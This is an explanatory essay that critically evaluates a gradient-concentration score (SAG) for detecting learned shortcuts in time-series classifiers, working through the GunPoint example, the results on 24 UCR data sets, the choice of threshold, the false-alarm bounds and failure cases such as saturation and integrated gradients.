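# Input gradients as a test for learned shortcuts, and what gradient concentration can and cannot show

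## What a shortcut is and what an input gradient measures

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a heartbeat trace or the output of an accelerometer. Time series classification means sorting such series into classes. Neural networks do this well. Their makers train them on a training set of series with known labels, then check them on a test set they have not seen. Sometimes a network learns a shortcut, which means it gets the training labels right by relying on a single value that indicates the class instead of the pattern its makers intended it to learn. One proposed test for shortcuts uses the input gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to a tiny change at each time step. The test flags a network if a single step accounts for a large share of the total. How useful the test is depends on what counts as a shortcut and what the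 gradient measures.

### GunPoint

The example is a small data set called GunPoint. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) reports that two of the people behind the archive, a public collection of time series for testing classifiers, made GunPoint in 2003, and that more than a thousand papers have used it since. A man and a woman each perform two movements in front of a camera. In the Gun class, the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, points it at a target for about a second, puts it back and lets the hand drop. In the Point class, the actor does the same with an index finger and no gun. Each series is the horizontal position of the right hand in 150 successive video frames. The data set has 50 series for training and 150 for testing, according to the documentation of *load_gunpoint*, a function in the Python time series library pyts.

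A person watching the recordings can see a real difference between the classes, of the kind a network ought to learn. An actor with a gun has to feel for the holster and so lowers the hand carefully. An actor without one lets the hand drop, and it swings slightly too far, so the correction leaves a dip in the curve.

It is easy to make a network learn a shortcut. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a small spike at a fixed position in every class 1 training series. When they retrained the network, its accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about chance.

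### The two parts of a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that the network relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but not where the network will be used. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on both the network and the world in which it is used. Natural features in GunPoint show why both conditions are necessary.

Dau and colleagues write that knowing the absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little on the existing recordings. But if the team filmed more material with the camera zoomed in, or with the woman in high heels, any algorithm that used the raw height would do much worse. The archive's maintainers therefore rescale each series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a classifier can't use the absolute height. Without the rescaling, a network could learn the height as a shortcut, but one that ignored the height would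 not have learned a shortcut. A network that relies completely on the dip has not learned a shortcut either, as long as people without guns continue to overshoot.

A feature can be prominent in the data without being a useful shortcut. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (2022) reports that algorithms which group the GunPoint series without using the labels often separate the two actors, a man and a woman, instead of the two classes, Gun and Point. The actor's identity is evidently conspicuous in the curves. But each actor appears equally often in both classes, so a network that sorted the series by actor alone would match the labels only about half the time, no better than guessing.

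*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) makes the same distinction between the opportunity for a shortcut in the data and the rule a network learns. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule. A fully connected network learns to use location, and its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters control for location.

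An ordinary test set doesn't expose a shortcut, because researchers usually split the available data at random into training and test sets, so any quirk of how the data were collected appears in both. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token in the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. Such a network still performs well on held-out scans from the original hospitals.

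Unlike the metal token, the spike that Ibarra and colleagues planted in GunPoint appeared only in the training series. Their test set therefore differed from the training data, and the drop in accuracy revealed the shortcut. Had the spike been an accident of the recording, it would have appeared in the test series too, and accuracy would presumably have stayed high. A test that examines the network itself is useful in that situation.

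An input-gradient test can at best show that a model relies on a feature, not whether relying on it is a mistake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data and uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Which correlations are spurious depends on the task. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to recognise waterbirds by their bodies, but it is the relevant feature if the aim is to sort pictures by habitat. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. In one of the survey's examples, models that used sensor data to predict product quality in sheet metal manufacturing relied on production speed when they should have relied on the forces on the metal. Recognising that mistake requires knowledge of sheet metal.

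### The input gradient

A network takes in a series x = (x₁, …, x_T) and returns a score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of that score with respect to each input value, one per time step. If the derivative at some step is 3, raising the value there by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass through the network, with the same algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, and much of the method's appeal is that it needs little computation.

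With two classes, the decision depends only on the margin m, which is the score of class 1 minus the score of class 0. The network predicts class 1 when m is positive, and it gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

One can also differentiate the loss, which is the quantity that training makes small. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, L = −log(the probability that the network gives to the correct class). Write y for the correct label, 0 or 1. The chain rule then gives, at every time step t,

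∂L/∂xₜ = (p − y) · ∂m/∂xₜ.

So for a single series the loss gradient is the margin gradient times one number, the network's error on that series.

For example, suppose a linear classifier with three time steps has the margin m = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. For the series (1, 1, 2), the margin is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 and p is about 0.88. The table below lists the gradients, and its last column gives step 1's share of the sum of their absolute values.

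| Gradient of | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Share of step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the margin | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 57% |
| the loss, if the correct class is 1 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 57% |
| the loss, if the correct class is 0 | 1.76 | −0.88 | 0.44 | 57% |

The signs flip with the label, and the gradient is about seven times larger when the network is wrong, but the proportions stay the same. They would be the same for any other series, because the gradient of a linear margin is its list of weights. The size of the loss gradient does depend on the series. For the series (5, 5, 10) with correct class 1, the margin is 10 and the factor p − y is about −0.00005, so a confident correct answer has almost no loss gradient. In a deep network, the margin gradient changes from one series to the next, and the proportions change with it.

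The input gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input value changes by a very small amount. The definition of a shortcut concerns reliance, or how much the network's decisions change when someone removes or replaces the information in that value.

### Where gradient explanations came from

An attribution method scores each input value by its importance to a prediction. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability as the score. Most methods at the time ranked features for a whole data set, but the paper aimed to show which features mattered in a particular case. Its main application was a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Compounds with an epoxide group mostly had gradients that pushed towards "mutagenic". Steroids with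 the same group did not, which agrees with an exception that toxicologists already knew about but nobody had built into the model. This is fairly good evidence that gradients can pick up real local structure.

Baehrens and colleagues distinguished their method from earlier work that omits features and records the change in the prediction. Their method describes how the prediction changes when a data point moves slightly. They acknowledged that the gradient can be zero in the middle of a cluster of data, even though the position of the cluster decides the class.

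Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and called the results saliency maps. They started from a linear model, where they took the size of a weight to show the importance of its pixel. (By this reasoning, step 1 is the most important step in the three-step classifier.) A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Small changes affect the score most at pixels with large derivatives, and Simonyan and his colleagues hoped these pixels would show where the object is.

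The maps located objects fairly well. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on class labels, and got a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on object locations, got 29.9%, but their own entry from the previous year was also trained on locations and got 50.0%. Since the maps located objects better than that entry did, they clearly contain information about what the network responds to. It is less clear how far this supports the claim that the network *relies* on each bright pixel, but that looser reading has lasted. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still explains a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at".

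If that reading is right, a saliency map of the chest X-ray would be bright at the metal token, and a radiologist would see the problem without waiting for scans from a new hospital. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) lists the search for biased predictions among the common uses of such explanations. For time series, Ibarra and colleagues replaced visual inspection with the Shortcut Aggregate Gradient (SAG) score, which is the share of a class's averaged loss gradient that falls on the single time step where it is largest. Computing the score requires no test data and no prior guess about the shortcut.

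### The inference in five premises

Ibarra and colleagues give their reasoning in a few lines. Shortcuts are often simple correlations that a network picks up easily, so they look for single points with abnormally high average gradients. When they had planted the spike in GunPoint, the average gradient for class 1 did gather at about the place of the spike, and they took this to show that the network had captured the unintended relationship. There the experimenters knew the answer beforehand. On a data set where nobody knows, the step from a high score to "this network has learned a shortcut", and from a low score to "it has not", needs more support. Written out, with "gradient profile" for the absolute value of the class-averaged loss gradient at each time step, it needs these premises:

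1. A large gradient at a time step means that the network relies on the value there.
2. The class average represents the series in the class.
3. A high score means an unusually concentrated gradient profile.
4. A network that relies on one time step has learned a shortcut.
5. A network that has learned a shortcut gets a high score.

Premise 1 has the longest history. Shah and colleagues test a closely related claim, their "Assumption (A)", that input values with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. Their assumption applies to one example at a time, but the SAG score comes from an average over many examples with different gradients, so premise 2 is also needed.

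In premise 3, "high" has to mean high compared with what networks without shortcuts produce, because some time step always has the largest share, in a healthy network as much as in a faulty one. With 150 steps, a perfectly even profile would give each step 0.67%, and no real profile is perfectly even.

Premise 4 moves from a claim about the network to a claim about the world. Suppose a network classified GunPoint recordings by a single value, at the time step where the dip is usually deepest. That value would still reflect how people without a holster lower their hands. Whether relying on it counts as a shortcut depends on whether it still predicts the class in future recordings, and the gradient contains no information about those.

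An alarm is justified only if the first four premises all hold. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if premise 5 holds, and the hand height gives reason to doubt that it does. In series that have not been rescaled, a camera placed closer for one class than for the other would shift or stretch all 150 values together. A network could rely entirely on that difference without any single time step standing out.

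## The per-class gradient score and its test on 24 datasets

### Computing the score

Ibarra and colleagues compute the SAG score once training is over, from the trained network and its training series. For a class c with n series, the procedure runs like this:

1. For each series i in the class, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss L with respect to the value at every time step t.
2. At each time step, average these n gradients, keeping their signs.
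3. Take the absolute value of each average. The result is the gradient profile of the class, δ(t,c) = |(1/n) · Σᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢₜ|.
4. Divide the largest value in the profile by the sum of all its values: SAG(c) = maxₜ δ(t,c) / Σₜ δ(t,c).
5. Do the same for the other class, and raise an alarm if either score exceeds a threshold ε = 0.15. The alarm names the class whose score is too high.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a class has three training series of five time steps each, with the loss gradients in the first three rows below.

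| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Series B | −0.70 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Series C | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Signed average | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gradient profile δ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The profile adds up to 0.87 and its largest value is 0.60, so the score is 0.60/0.87, or about 0.69. Step 1 holds 69% of the averaged gradient. (The threshold of 0.15 would make no sense for series this short, since even a perfectly flat profile over five steps scores 0.20.)

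The order of the second and third operations affects the score. At step 3, series A and B have large gradients of opposite sign, which nearly cancel when averaged. Taking absolute values before averaging would give 0.22 there instead of 0.02, and the score would drop from 0.69 to 0.56. The published formula averages first, but the paper doesn't comment on the choice. Ibarra and colleagues link to their source code, and anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers should check that the code also averages first, because the other order would give different scores for any network whose gradients differ in sign within a class.

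The division in the fourth operation removes the overall size of the gradients from the score, so making every loss gradient in a class a thousand times smaller would not change it. This is useful because a confident, correct network has loss gradients close to zero, and raw gradient size would be a poor way to compare two networks.

The score also omits the position of the peak. A score of 0.69 means that one step holds 69% of the total, whether that step is the first or the last, and only the profile shows which step it is. The score measures how much a single time step dominates the profile of one class. Ibarra and colleagues instead describe it as the extent to which "a single class dominates" the distribution of gradient importance, which can't be right because each class has its own profile and its own score.

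### Two networks for each data set

To test the score, Ibarra and colleagues needed networks that had definitely learned a shortcut and networks that presumably had not. They took the 40 data sets in the UCR archive that have two classes, fewer than 1,000 training series and at most 1,000 time steps. The ones in the results contain heart and brain recordings, spectra of food samples, share prices, readings from sensors and household devices, and outlines of objects converted to series. The series range from 24 to 900 steps, and some of the training sets have only 20 series.

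They trained the same kind of network twice for each data set. The clean model learned from the original data. For the spiked model, they added a spike at the first time step of every class 1 training series and left the class 0 training series and the test set unchanged. The network was ResNet18, an 18-layer design that became popular for classifying images and also does well on time series. They trained each model with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.001 for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

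Since a network might ignore the spike, Ibarra and colleagues compared the two models' losses on the unspiked test set. They judged, without giving a numerical rule, that the spike had clearly done harm in 24 of the 40 data sets, and they tested the SAG score only on those 24. They show example loss curves for Coffee, WormsTwoClass and Yoga, where the test loss is much higher after they add the spike.

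This is a reasonable way to establish the right answers because it checks reliance by its effect on performance, without using gradients, so the test of the score isn't circular. For each of the 24 datasets, the score should raise an alarm for class 1 of the spiked model, but not for class 0 or for either class of the clean model.

### GunPoint and the robot dog

In GunPoint, the planted spike raised the score of class 1 from 0.0356 to 0.2176, well past the threshold. The score of class 0 rose only from 0.0350 to 0.0469. Ibarra and colleagues' plots show that the clean model's gradient is spread fairly evenly over the 150 steps, with slightly larger values for class 1. In the spiked model, only the profile of class 1 has a peak near the spike.

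The fall in accuracy from 90% to 49% on the 150 test series is also consistent with the network relying on the spike. A network that used only the spike would assign every test series to class 0, because none of them contains a spike. It would then be right about half the time, since the two classes are about equal in size. The paper doesn't break the errors down by class, so this is only the most likely explanation, but a 41-point drop is far too large to be chance in a test set of this size.

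Ibarra and colleagues also conclude from the peak that the shortcut kept the network from learning anything meaningful elsewhere in class 1. The gradient is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy. A score of 0.2176 means that 78% of the averaged gradient lies outside the peak, which is typical. The highest score in their results is 0.3432, for a set of heartbeat recordings called ECGFiveDays, and even there the largest step holds only about a third of the total. "Concentrated" here means much more concentrated than in the clean model, and doesn't imply that the network is insensitive to everything else.

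The paper's second detailed case is SonyAIBORobotSurface2, a data set from a Sony robot dog. The robot walked over different surfaces while an accelerometer inside it recorded its movements. The data set contains only the forward and backward acceleration, in series of 65 steps, and has just 27 training series. The task is to tell cement (class 0) from carpet (class 1).

Here the planted spike looks like the robot jolting forward at the start of each walk on carpet. A similar jolt could occur naturally if, for instance, an assistant always gave the robot a little push at the edge of the carpet. The network could then recognise the push instead of the carpet, and nobody would notice until the robot walked onto a carpet without a push.

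With the spike in place, the test loss stopped improving after about 20 epochs and stayed flat for the remaining 80 or so, while the clean model kept improving until about epoch 30. The averaged gradient had varied over a similar range along the whole series, but now its largest values were at the beginning and it stayed nearer to zero afterwards. The score of class 1 rose from 0.0509 to 0.1762, and that of class 0 from 0.0569 to 0.0605. The test therefore flagged the right class, but by a small margin. Only one other spiked class cleared the threshold by less, and a threshold of 0.18 would have missed the spike in the robot data. The paper reports only loss curves for this case, not accuracies, so we can't tell how many surfaces the robot would have misclassified.

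### The results for all 24 data sets

None of the 24 clean models set off an alarm. Of the 24 spiked models, 19 had a class 1 score above 0.15, which gives the detection rate of 79% that Ibarra and colleagues report. They also report 83% accuracy for class 0 of the spiked models, which means that the untouched class was wrongly flagged in 4 of them. The nine data sets with some kind of error are these:

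| Data set | Steps | Class 1, clean | Class 0, spiked | Class 1, spiked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 286 | 0.0313 | 0.0318 | 0.1123 | missed |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 288 | 0.0666 | 0.0284 | 0.0247 | missed |
| ECG200 | 96 | 0.0642 | 0.1430 | 0.1030 | missed |
| Epilepsy2 | 178 | 0.0405 | 0.0461 | 0.0724 | missed |
| MoteStrain | 84 | 0.0816 | 0.0552 | 0.1363 | missed |
| Ham | 431 | 0.0168 | 0.1860 | 0.2935 | both classes flagged |
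| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 0.0992 | 0.1527 | 0.2511 | both classes flagged |
| PowerCons | 144 | 0.0393 | 0.1644 | 0.2536 | both classes flagged |
| SharePriceIncrease | 60 | 0.0559 | 0.2566 | 0.1994 | both classes flagged |

Among the misses, MoteStrain came close to the threshold, and the score for Coffee more than tripled without reaching it. Missing Coffee is awkward because the paper uses it as one of three data sets to show how much harm a spike can do. In DodgerLoopWeekend, planting the spike made the profile of class 1 *less* concentrated, and the score fell from 0.0666 to 0.0247, so no sensible threshold would catch it. Yet the network had evidently learned the shortcut, since otherwise the data set would not have been among the 24.

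Of the 24 data sets, 15 have at most 100 training series, and all five misses are among them. This may be because averages over fewer series are less stable, but the pattern is weak evidence, since misses falling at random would all land among those 15 about 7% of the time. The misses don't depend on series length in any simple way, because the test found the spike in every data set with series shorter than 84 steps or longer than 288.

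An alarm in class 0 of a spiked model correctly indicates that the network has learned a shortcut, but it points to the wrong class. A network can recognise class 0 by the absence of a spike, but the spikes themselves are all in class 1. Someone who acted on the alarm and looked only at the class 0 series would therefore find nothing unusual at the first step.

In the four data sets where this happened, the test also flagged class 1, so the user would at least look at both classes. But a user who trusted the higher score would pick the wrong class in SharePriceIncrease, where class 0 scored 0.2566 and class 1 scored 0.1994. Class 0 also outscored class 1 in ECG200 and DodgerLoopWeekend, though neither class reached the threshold. The test flagged class 1 and not class 0 in only 15 of the 24 spiked models (63%), so the 79% figure overstates how often the test locates the shortcut.

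The paper also counts a detection whenever the score of class 1 exceeds 0.15, whether the peak is at the first step or elsewhere. The plots for GunPoint and the robot show the peak in about the right place, but for most of the others the table of scores doesn't show where it is.

ItalyPowerDemand and Ham count as the same error, but the spike affected their class 0 scores very differently. In ItalyPowerDemand, the score rose only slightly, from 0.1457 in the clean model to 0.1527 in the spiked one, but that was enough to cross the threshold. In Ham, it rose from 0.0260 to 0.1860, so something about the spike must have changed the profile.

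The strongest result in the table, which the paper doesn't emphasise, is that class 1 had a higher score in the spiked model than in the clean one in 23 of the 24 data sets. The median score rose from about 0.05 to about 0.21, and the score for WormsTwoClass rose more than thirtyfold. The two networks for each data set differ in the planted spike and perhaps in the random numbers used in training, but chance alone would be very unlikely to raise the score in 23 of 24 cases. So the spike clearly affects the gradient profile, usually in the direction that Ibarra and colleagues expected.

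A person with a suspect network can't make that comparison. They have one network, trained on data that may contain a shortcut, and none trained on clean data to compare it with. The test can therefore help them only if a fixed threshold separates networks with shortcuts from networks without, across datasets that differ in length, noise and subject.

### The threshold and the false-alarm rate

The highest score of any clean model is 0.1457, for ItalyPowerDemand, just under the threshold of 0.15. Ibarra and colleagues don't explain where 0.15 comes from, and they report no separate set of data on which they tried it out. They may have chosen it after seeing the scores. If so, the absence of false alarms is partly a result of that choice rather than evidence that the test works.

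The table of scores allows anyone to work out how other thresholds would have performed on the same networks:

| Threshold | Spiked class found (of 24) | Clean models flagged (of 24) | Untouched class flagged in spiked models (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.13 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.15 | 19 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.17 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.17 would have found the same 19 spikes, also without flagging any clean model, and would have halved the number of alarms for the wrong class. This is weak evidence against tuning, because someone fitting the threshold to these results would have had a reason to pick 0.17. The value 0.15 may just be a round number that worked. The table also shows that the results for the clean models and for class 1 stay the same only within a narrow range of thresholds, from 0.1457 to 0.1749, and that at least one of them gets worse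 outside it.

Twenty-four clean models are a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate, however the threshold was chosen. If the test's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms on 24 independent datasets is (1 − f)²⁴. That chance is 29% when f is 5%, and it falls to 5% when f reaches 11.7%. By the usual one-sided 95% standard, the result therefore rules out false-alarm rates above about 12% but is compatible with any lower rate.

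The data set is a safer unit for this bound than the class, because the two class scores from one network are not independent. They were 0.0350 and 0.0356 in the clean GunPoint model, and similarly close in most of the other clean models. None of the 48 clean class scores exceeded the threshold, so treating them as independent would lower the bound to about 6%.

The bound of 12% has the attractive property that it doesn't depend on how Ibarra and colleagues arrived at 0.15. Imagine the least favourable history, in which they looked at the clean scores and put the threshold right above the highest. Now add a twenty-fifth clean data set of the same general kind. Each of the 25 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the newcomer has a 1 in 25 chance of beating all the others. The expected false-alarm rate is then about 4%, and the 95% bound is still 11.7%. (The actual threshold is slightly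 above the highest clean score, so the true rate can only be the same or lower.)

But the 24 datasets are not like a random sample of the data on which people would use the test, although both numbers are calculated as if they were. Ibarra and colleagues selected them for how their networks reacted to a spike. Some are closely related, such as the two sets of finger bone outlines and the two ToeSegmentation sets, so they provide less information than 24 unrelated datasets would. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm also has the shortest series, at 24 steps, which suggests that users with short series should expect more false alarms than the average indicates.

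The clean models may not all be clean. Ibarra and colleagues treat the original UCR data as free of point shortcuts because they haven't planted any. Most of the archive probably is free of them, but accuracy on an ordinary test set would not reveal a natural shortcut. If a supposedly clean model had learned one and the score failed to flag it, the tally would count that miss as a success.

The detection rate is also uncertain because the sample is small. The paper puts the rate "near 4 in 5", based on 19 successes in 24 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 93%.

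### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose a company has 1,000 networks, 100 of which have learned a shortcut of the kind in the experiment. With a detection rate of 79%, the test finds 79 of them. The test raised no false alarms in the experiment, but its false-alarm rate could be as high as the upper bound of 11.7%. At that rate, it would also flag about 105 of the 900 networks without the shortcut, and only 79 of its 184 alarms, or 43%, would be correct.

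The percentage of alarms that would be right depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common shortcuts are, which nobody knows. The next table shows this percentage under several assumptions, all with a detection rate of 79%.

| Networks with a shortcut | False-alarm rate 4% | False-alarm rate 11.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 12% |
| 10% | 69% | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |

The 4% column is closer to a best guess, since 4% is the expected false-alarm rate if the threshold equals the highest clean score. At that rate, about two in three alarms would be correct when 10% of networks have a shortcut. The uncertainty about the detection rate matters much less. With the same 10% and the worst-case false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms falls from 43% to 35% if the detection rate is lowered to 58%, and rises to 47% if the detection rate is raised to 93%.

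An alarm is more likely to be correct when the user already has a reason to suspect a shortcut. In the bottom row, half the networks have shortcuts, so it is fairly safe to assume that a network that triggers an alarm has one. A score of 0.18, for example, therefore deserves more attention in a network that has just failed at a new site than in one of a thousand networks in a routine check.

If 100 of 1,000 networks have a shortcut and the false-alarm rate is 4%, the test gives no alarm for 885 networks, 21 of which have a shortcut. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the risk that a network has a shortcut from 10% to about 2%. But this calculation covers only shortcuts that resemble the planted ones, at a single fixed time step.

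### The cases that are missing

Every network in the results is a ResNet18, and every class 1 series has its planted spike at the first time step. Both choices make the experiment easier to interpret but its result harder to generalize. Networks like ResNet18 usually pad both ends of a series with zeros, so a spike at the first step has zeros on one side and real data on the other. The network may therefore respond to it differently than to a spike in the middle, and the paper reports no scores for spikes in other positions.

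The spike was also present in every class 1 training series and absent from every class 0 series, unless one happened to start with a similar value. Natural shortcuts, such as the metal token in the X-ray scans, are seldom this reliable. It is an open question how the score behaves when a cue appears in, for example, 80% of one class and 10% of the other. The height of the spike could matter too, but Ibarra and colleagues call it small without giving a number.

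They also don't report repeated runs. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so two networks trained on the same data can have different gradient profiles. The table gives one score for each class of each network and doesn't show how much that score would vary between runs. This hardly matters for WormsTwoClass, where the score went from 0.0094 to 0.2996, but a second run could easily have changed the verdict for MoteStrain (0.1363), Lightning2 (0.1749) or the clean ItalyPowerDemand (0.1457). There seems to be no independent replication that would settle the matter.

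There is better evidence that the underlying problem isn't limited to ResNet18. *Revising Time Series Models by Constraining their Explanations* (2025) reports that leading networks for classifying and forecasting time series go wrong when the data contain shortcuts. It used several data sets with planted shortcuts and a new industrial one, P2S, whose shortcuts are real and annotated. It did not test the SAG score, but P2S would be a natural place to try it because, unlike the 24 UCR data sets, it has shortcuts that nobody designed and whose locations are known.

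The same work also proposes correcting networks by giving them feedback on their explanations. The feedback can cover frequencies as well as time steps, because some shortcuts, such as a faint hum from a machine that was running during all the class 1 recordings, have no specific location in time. A planted spike does, so testing with one can't show how the SAG score handles these shortcuts.

The most regrettable gap is that Ibarra and colleagues left out 16 data sets. They had good grounds for not counting these as shortcuts, since the spike had not visibly hurt the network. The spiked models from these data sets would still be valuable as controls, because their training data contain a perfect cue at a fixed position and the networks seem to have made little use of it. If the SAG score had stayed low for them, that would have been good evidence that it responds to what the network has learned.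 If it had risen anyway, the alarms in the other 24 would be weaker evidence of learned shortcuts, because the score might be responding only to an unusual value in the data.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) did include a control of this kind. It tested a different detector, which looks for recurring events in the parts of a recording that an explanation method marks as important. The experimenters created data with five spurious correlations and checked which of them the networks had actually learned as shortcuts. The networks had learned four. The detector described three of these clearly. It also indicated a shortcut in the fourth case, but described a continuous sound when the true cue was wind. It raised no false alarms for networks that had not learned a shortcut. Five correlations are too few to estimate any rate, so the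 study can't show that this detector is more reliable than the SAG score. However, its design does separate cues that a network uses from cues that are merely present, and the experiment on 24 datasets never tests the SAG score on that distinction.

The excluded datasets would also have helped estimate the false-alarm rate, since each has a clean model too. If all 40 clean models had stayed below the threshold, the upper bound on that rate would have been about 7% instead of 12%. The experimenters had already trained the networks for the excluded datasets to compare loss curves, so computing the missing scores would have taken only one more backward pass for each training series.

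## Whether a large gradient means that the network relies on that time step

The gradient can be large for an input value that has almost no influence on the network's decisions, and close to zero for a value that determines all of them. In either case, the SAG score is not a reliable measure of how much the network relies on a time step. Two small invented networks, each with 100 time steps, show how this can happen, but not how common it is.

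### A large gradient on a step that hardly matters

Suppose the margin of a network is

m = 10x₁ + 0.1(x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀).

The value at step 1 is nearly the same in every recording, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The other 99 steps vary independently of one another, with a standard deviation of 1. Because the margin is linear, its gradient is the same for every series: 10 at step 1 and 0.1 at every other step. The SAG score is therefore 10/(10 + 99 × 0.1), or 0.50, in both classes. This is more than three times the threshold and higher than any score that Ibarra and colleagues report.

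Yet step 1 has almost no effect on the decisions. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. Step 1 contributes 10² × 0.001² = 0.0001 and the other steps together contribute 99 × 0.1² = 0.99, so step 1 supplies about 0.01% of the margin's variance. If someone replaced x₁ with its average in every series, the margin would typically change by 0.01, and about 3 decisions in 1,000 would flip. (The last figure assumes normally distributed values and a margin that averages zero.)

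The gradient measures the effect of a change of a given size, but not whether changes of that size occur. One remedy is to multiply each step's gradient by the standard deviation of the values at that step, which reduces step 1's share from 50% to 0.1%. The standard deviation would have to be calculated over both classes together, because a spike of constant height adds no variation within its own class. The published score doesn't include this correction, and the UCR archive's rescaling doesn't provide it either, because it rescales each series as a whole and leaves some steps much less variable than others.

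Trained networks may rarely look like this. Training changes a weight of a linear classifier in proportion to the input value at that step, so a step that is always close to zero gains little weight. A step with a constant non-zero value is more of a concern, because the network can use it as an offset and give it a large weight even though it doesn't separate the classes. But the test flagged none of the 24 clean models, so this can't be very common in networks like those.

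### A small gradient on the step that decides everything

Now suppose that the margin is

m = tanh(5(x₁ − 0.5)) + 0.001(x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀₀).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Class 1 has a spike of height 2 at the first step, where class 0 has the value 0. The other steps again have a standard deviation of 1, so together they move the margin by only about 0.01.

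| | Class 0 (x₁ = 0) | Class 1 (x₁ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of step 1 to the margin | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| Margin gradient at step 1 | 0.133 | 0.000006 |
| Margin gradient at each other step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SAG score | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The network relies almost entirely on step 1, and removing the spike would switch every class 1 decision to class 0. But a spike of height 2 lies far out on the flat part of the curve, where making it slightly taller or shorter changes nothing. This is called saturation. The class 0 series lie closer to the sloped part, so a small rise at step 1 moves their margin noticeably, and the test flags class 0, the class without the spike.

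In three of the 24 data sets, the untouched class had a higher score than the spiked one. Saturation might explain this, though nobody seems to have checked. The spiked class had the higher score in the other 21, so saturation is evidently not the usual case.

Even the wrong-class alarm depends on where the curve is steep. If the middle of the curve moves from 0.5 to 1, both classes lie on flat parts, and the gradient at step 1 falls to 0.0009 for each. Both classes then score 0.01, the same as a perfectly even profile. The test therefore gives no alarm, although the network's decision still depends only on the spike.

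Only the low-variance network is a counterexample to premise 1. The saturated network is consistent with premise 1, because its one large gradient is at the step it relies on, but it contradicts premise 5, that a network with a shortcut gets a high score.

### Integrated gradients

The usual reply to saturation is a method called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017. It starts from a baseline series x′ that is supposed to contain no information and moves in a straight line to the actual series x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered at each step. For a single-channel series, the formula in *TIMING* (2025), a paper on adapting the method to time series, comes to

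IGₜ(x) = (xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₜ dα,

where F is the output to be explained. The baseline for time series is typically zero at every step.

The method works well for class 1 when applied to the margin of the saturated network. The path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope, so the integral includes the entire rise of the curve, 1.00 − (−0.99) = 1.99. The absolute attributions of the other 99 steps add up to about 0.08, so the spike accounts for about 96% of the total.

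The method takes more computation because it needs a backward pass at many points along the path instead of just one. The path also passes through series of a kind the network was not trained on. For example, a series halfway between a flat baseline and the original has half the original's standard deviation.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. With a baseline of zero, step 1 gets an attribution of exactly zero in class 0, although the missing spike also determines how those series are classified. Another possible baseline is the average training series, where x₁ is 1 if the classes are equally large. The spike then gets only 0.013 in class 1, while step 1 gets −1.97 in class 0. This baseline therefore brings back the error that integrated gradients were supposed to correct, on the same network and data.

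*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses handwritten digits to show that integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline. It compares two networks that compute the same function, except that one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both networks. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps, because zero is black for the first network and white for the second. The maps matched when the baseline was a black image for both.

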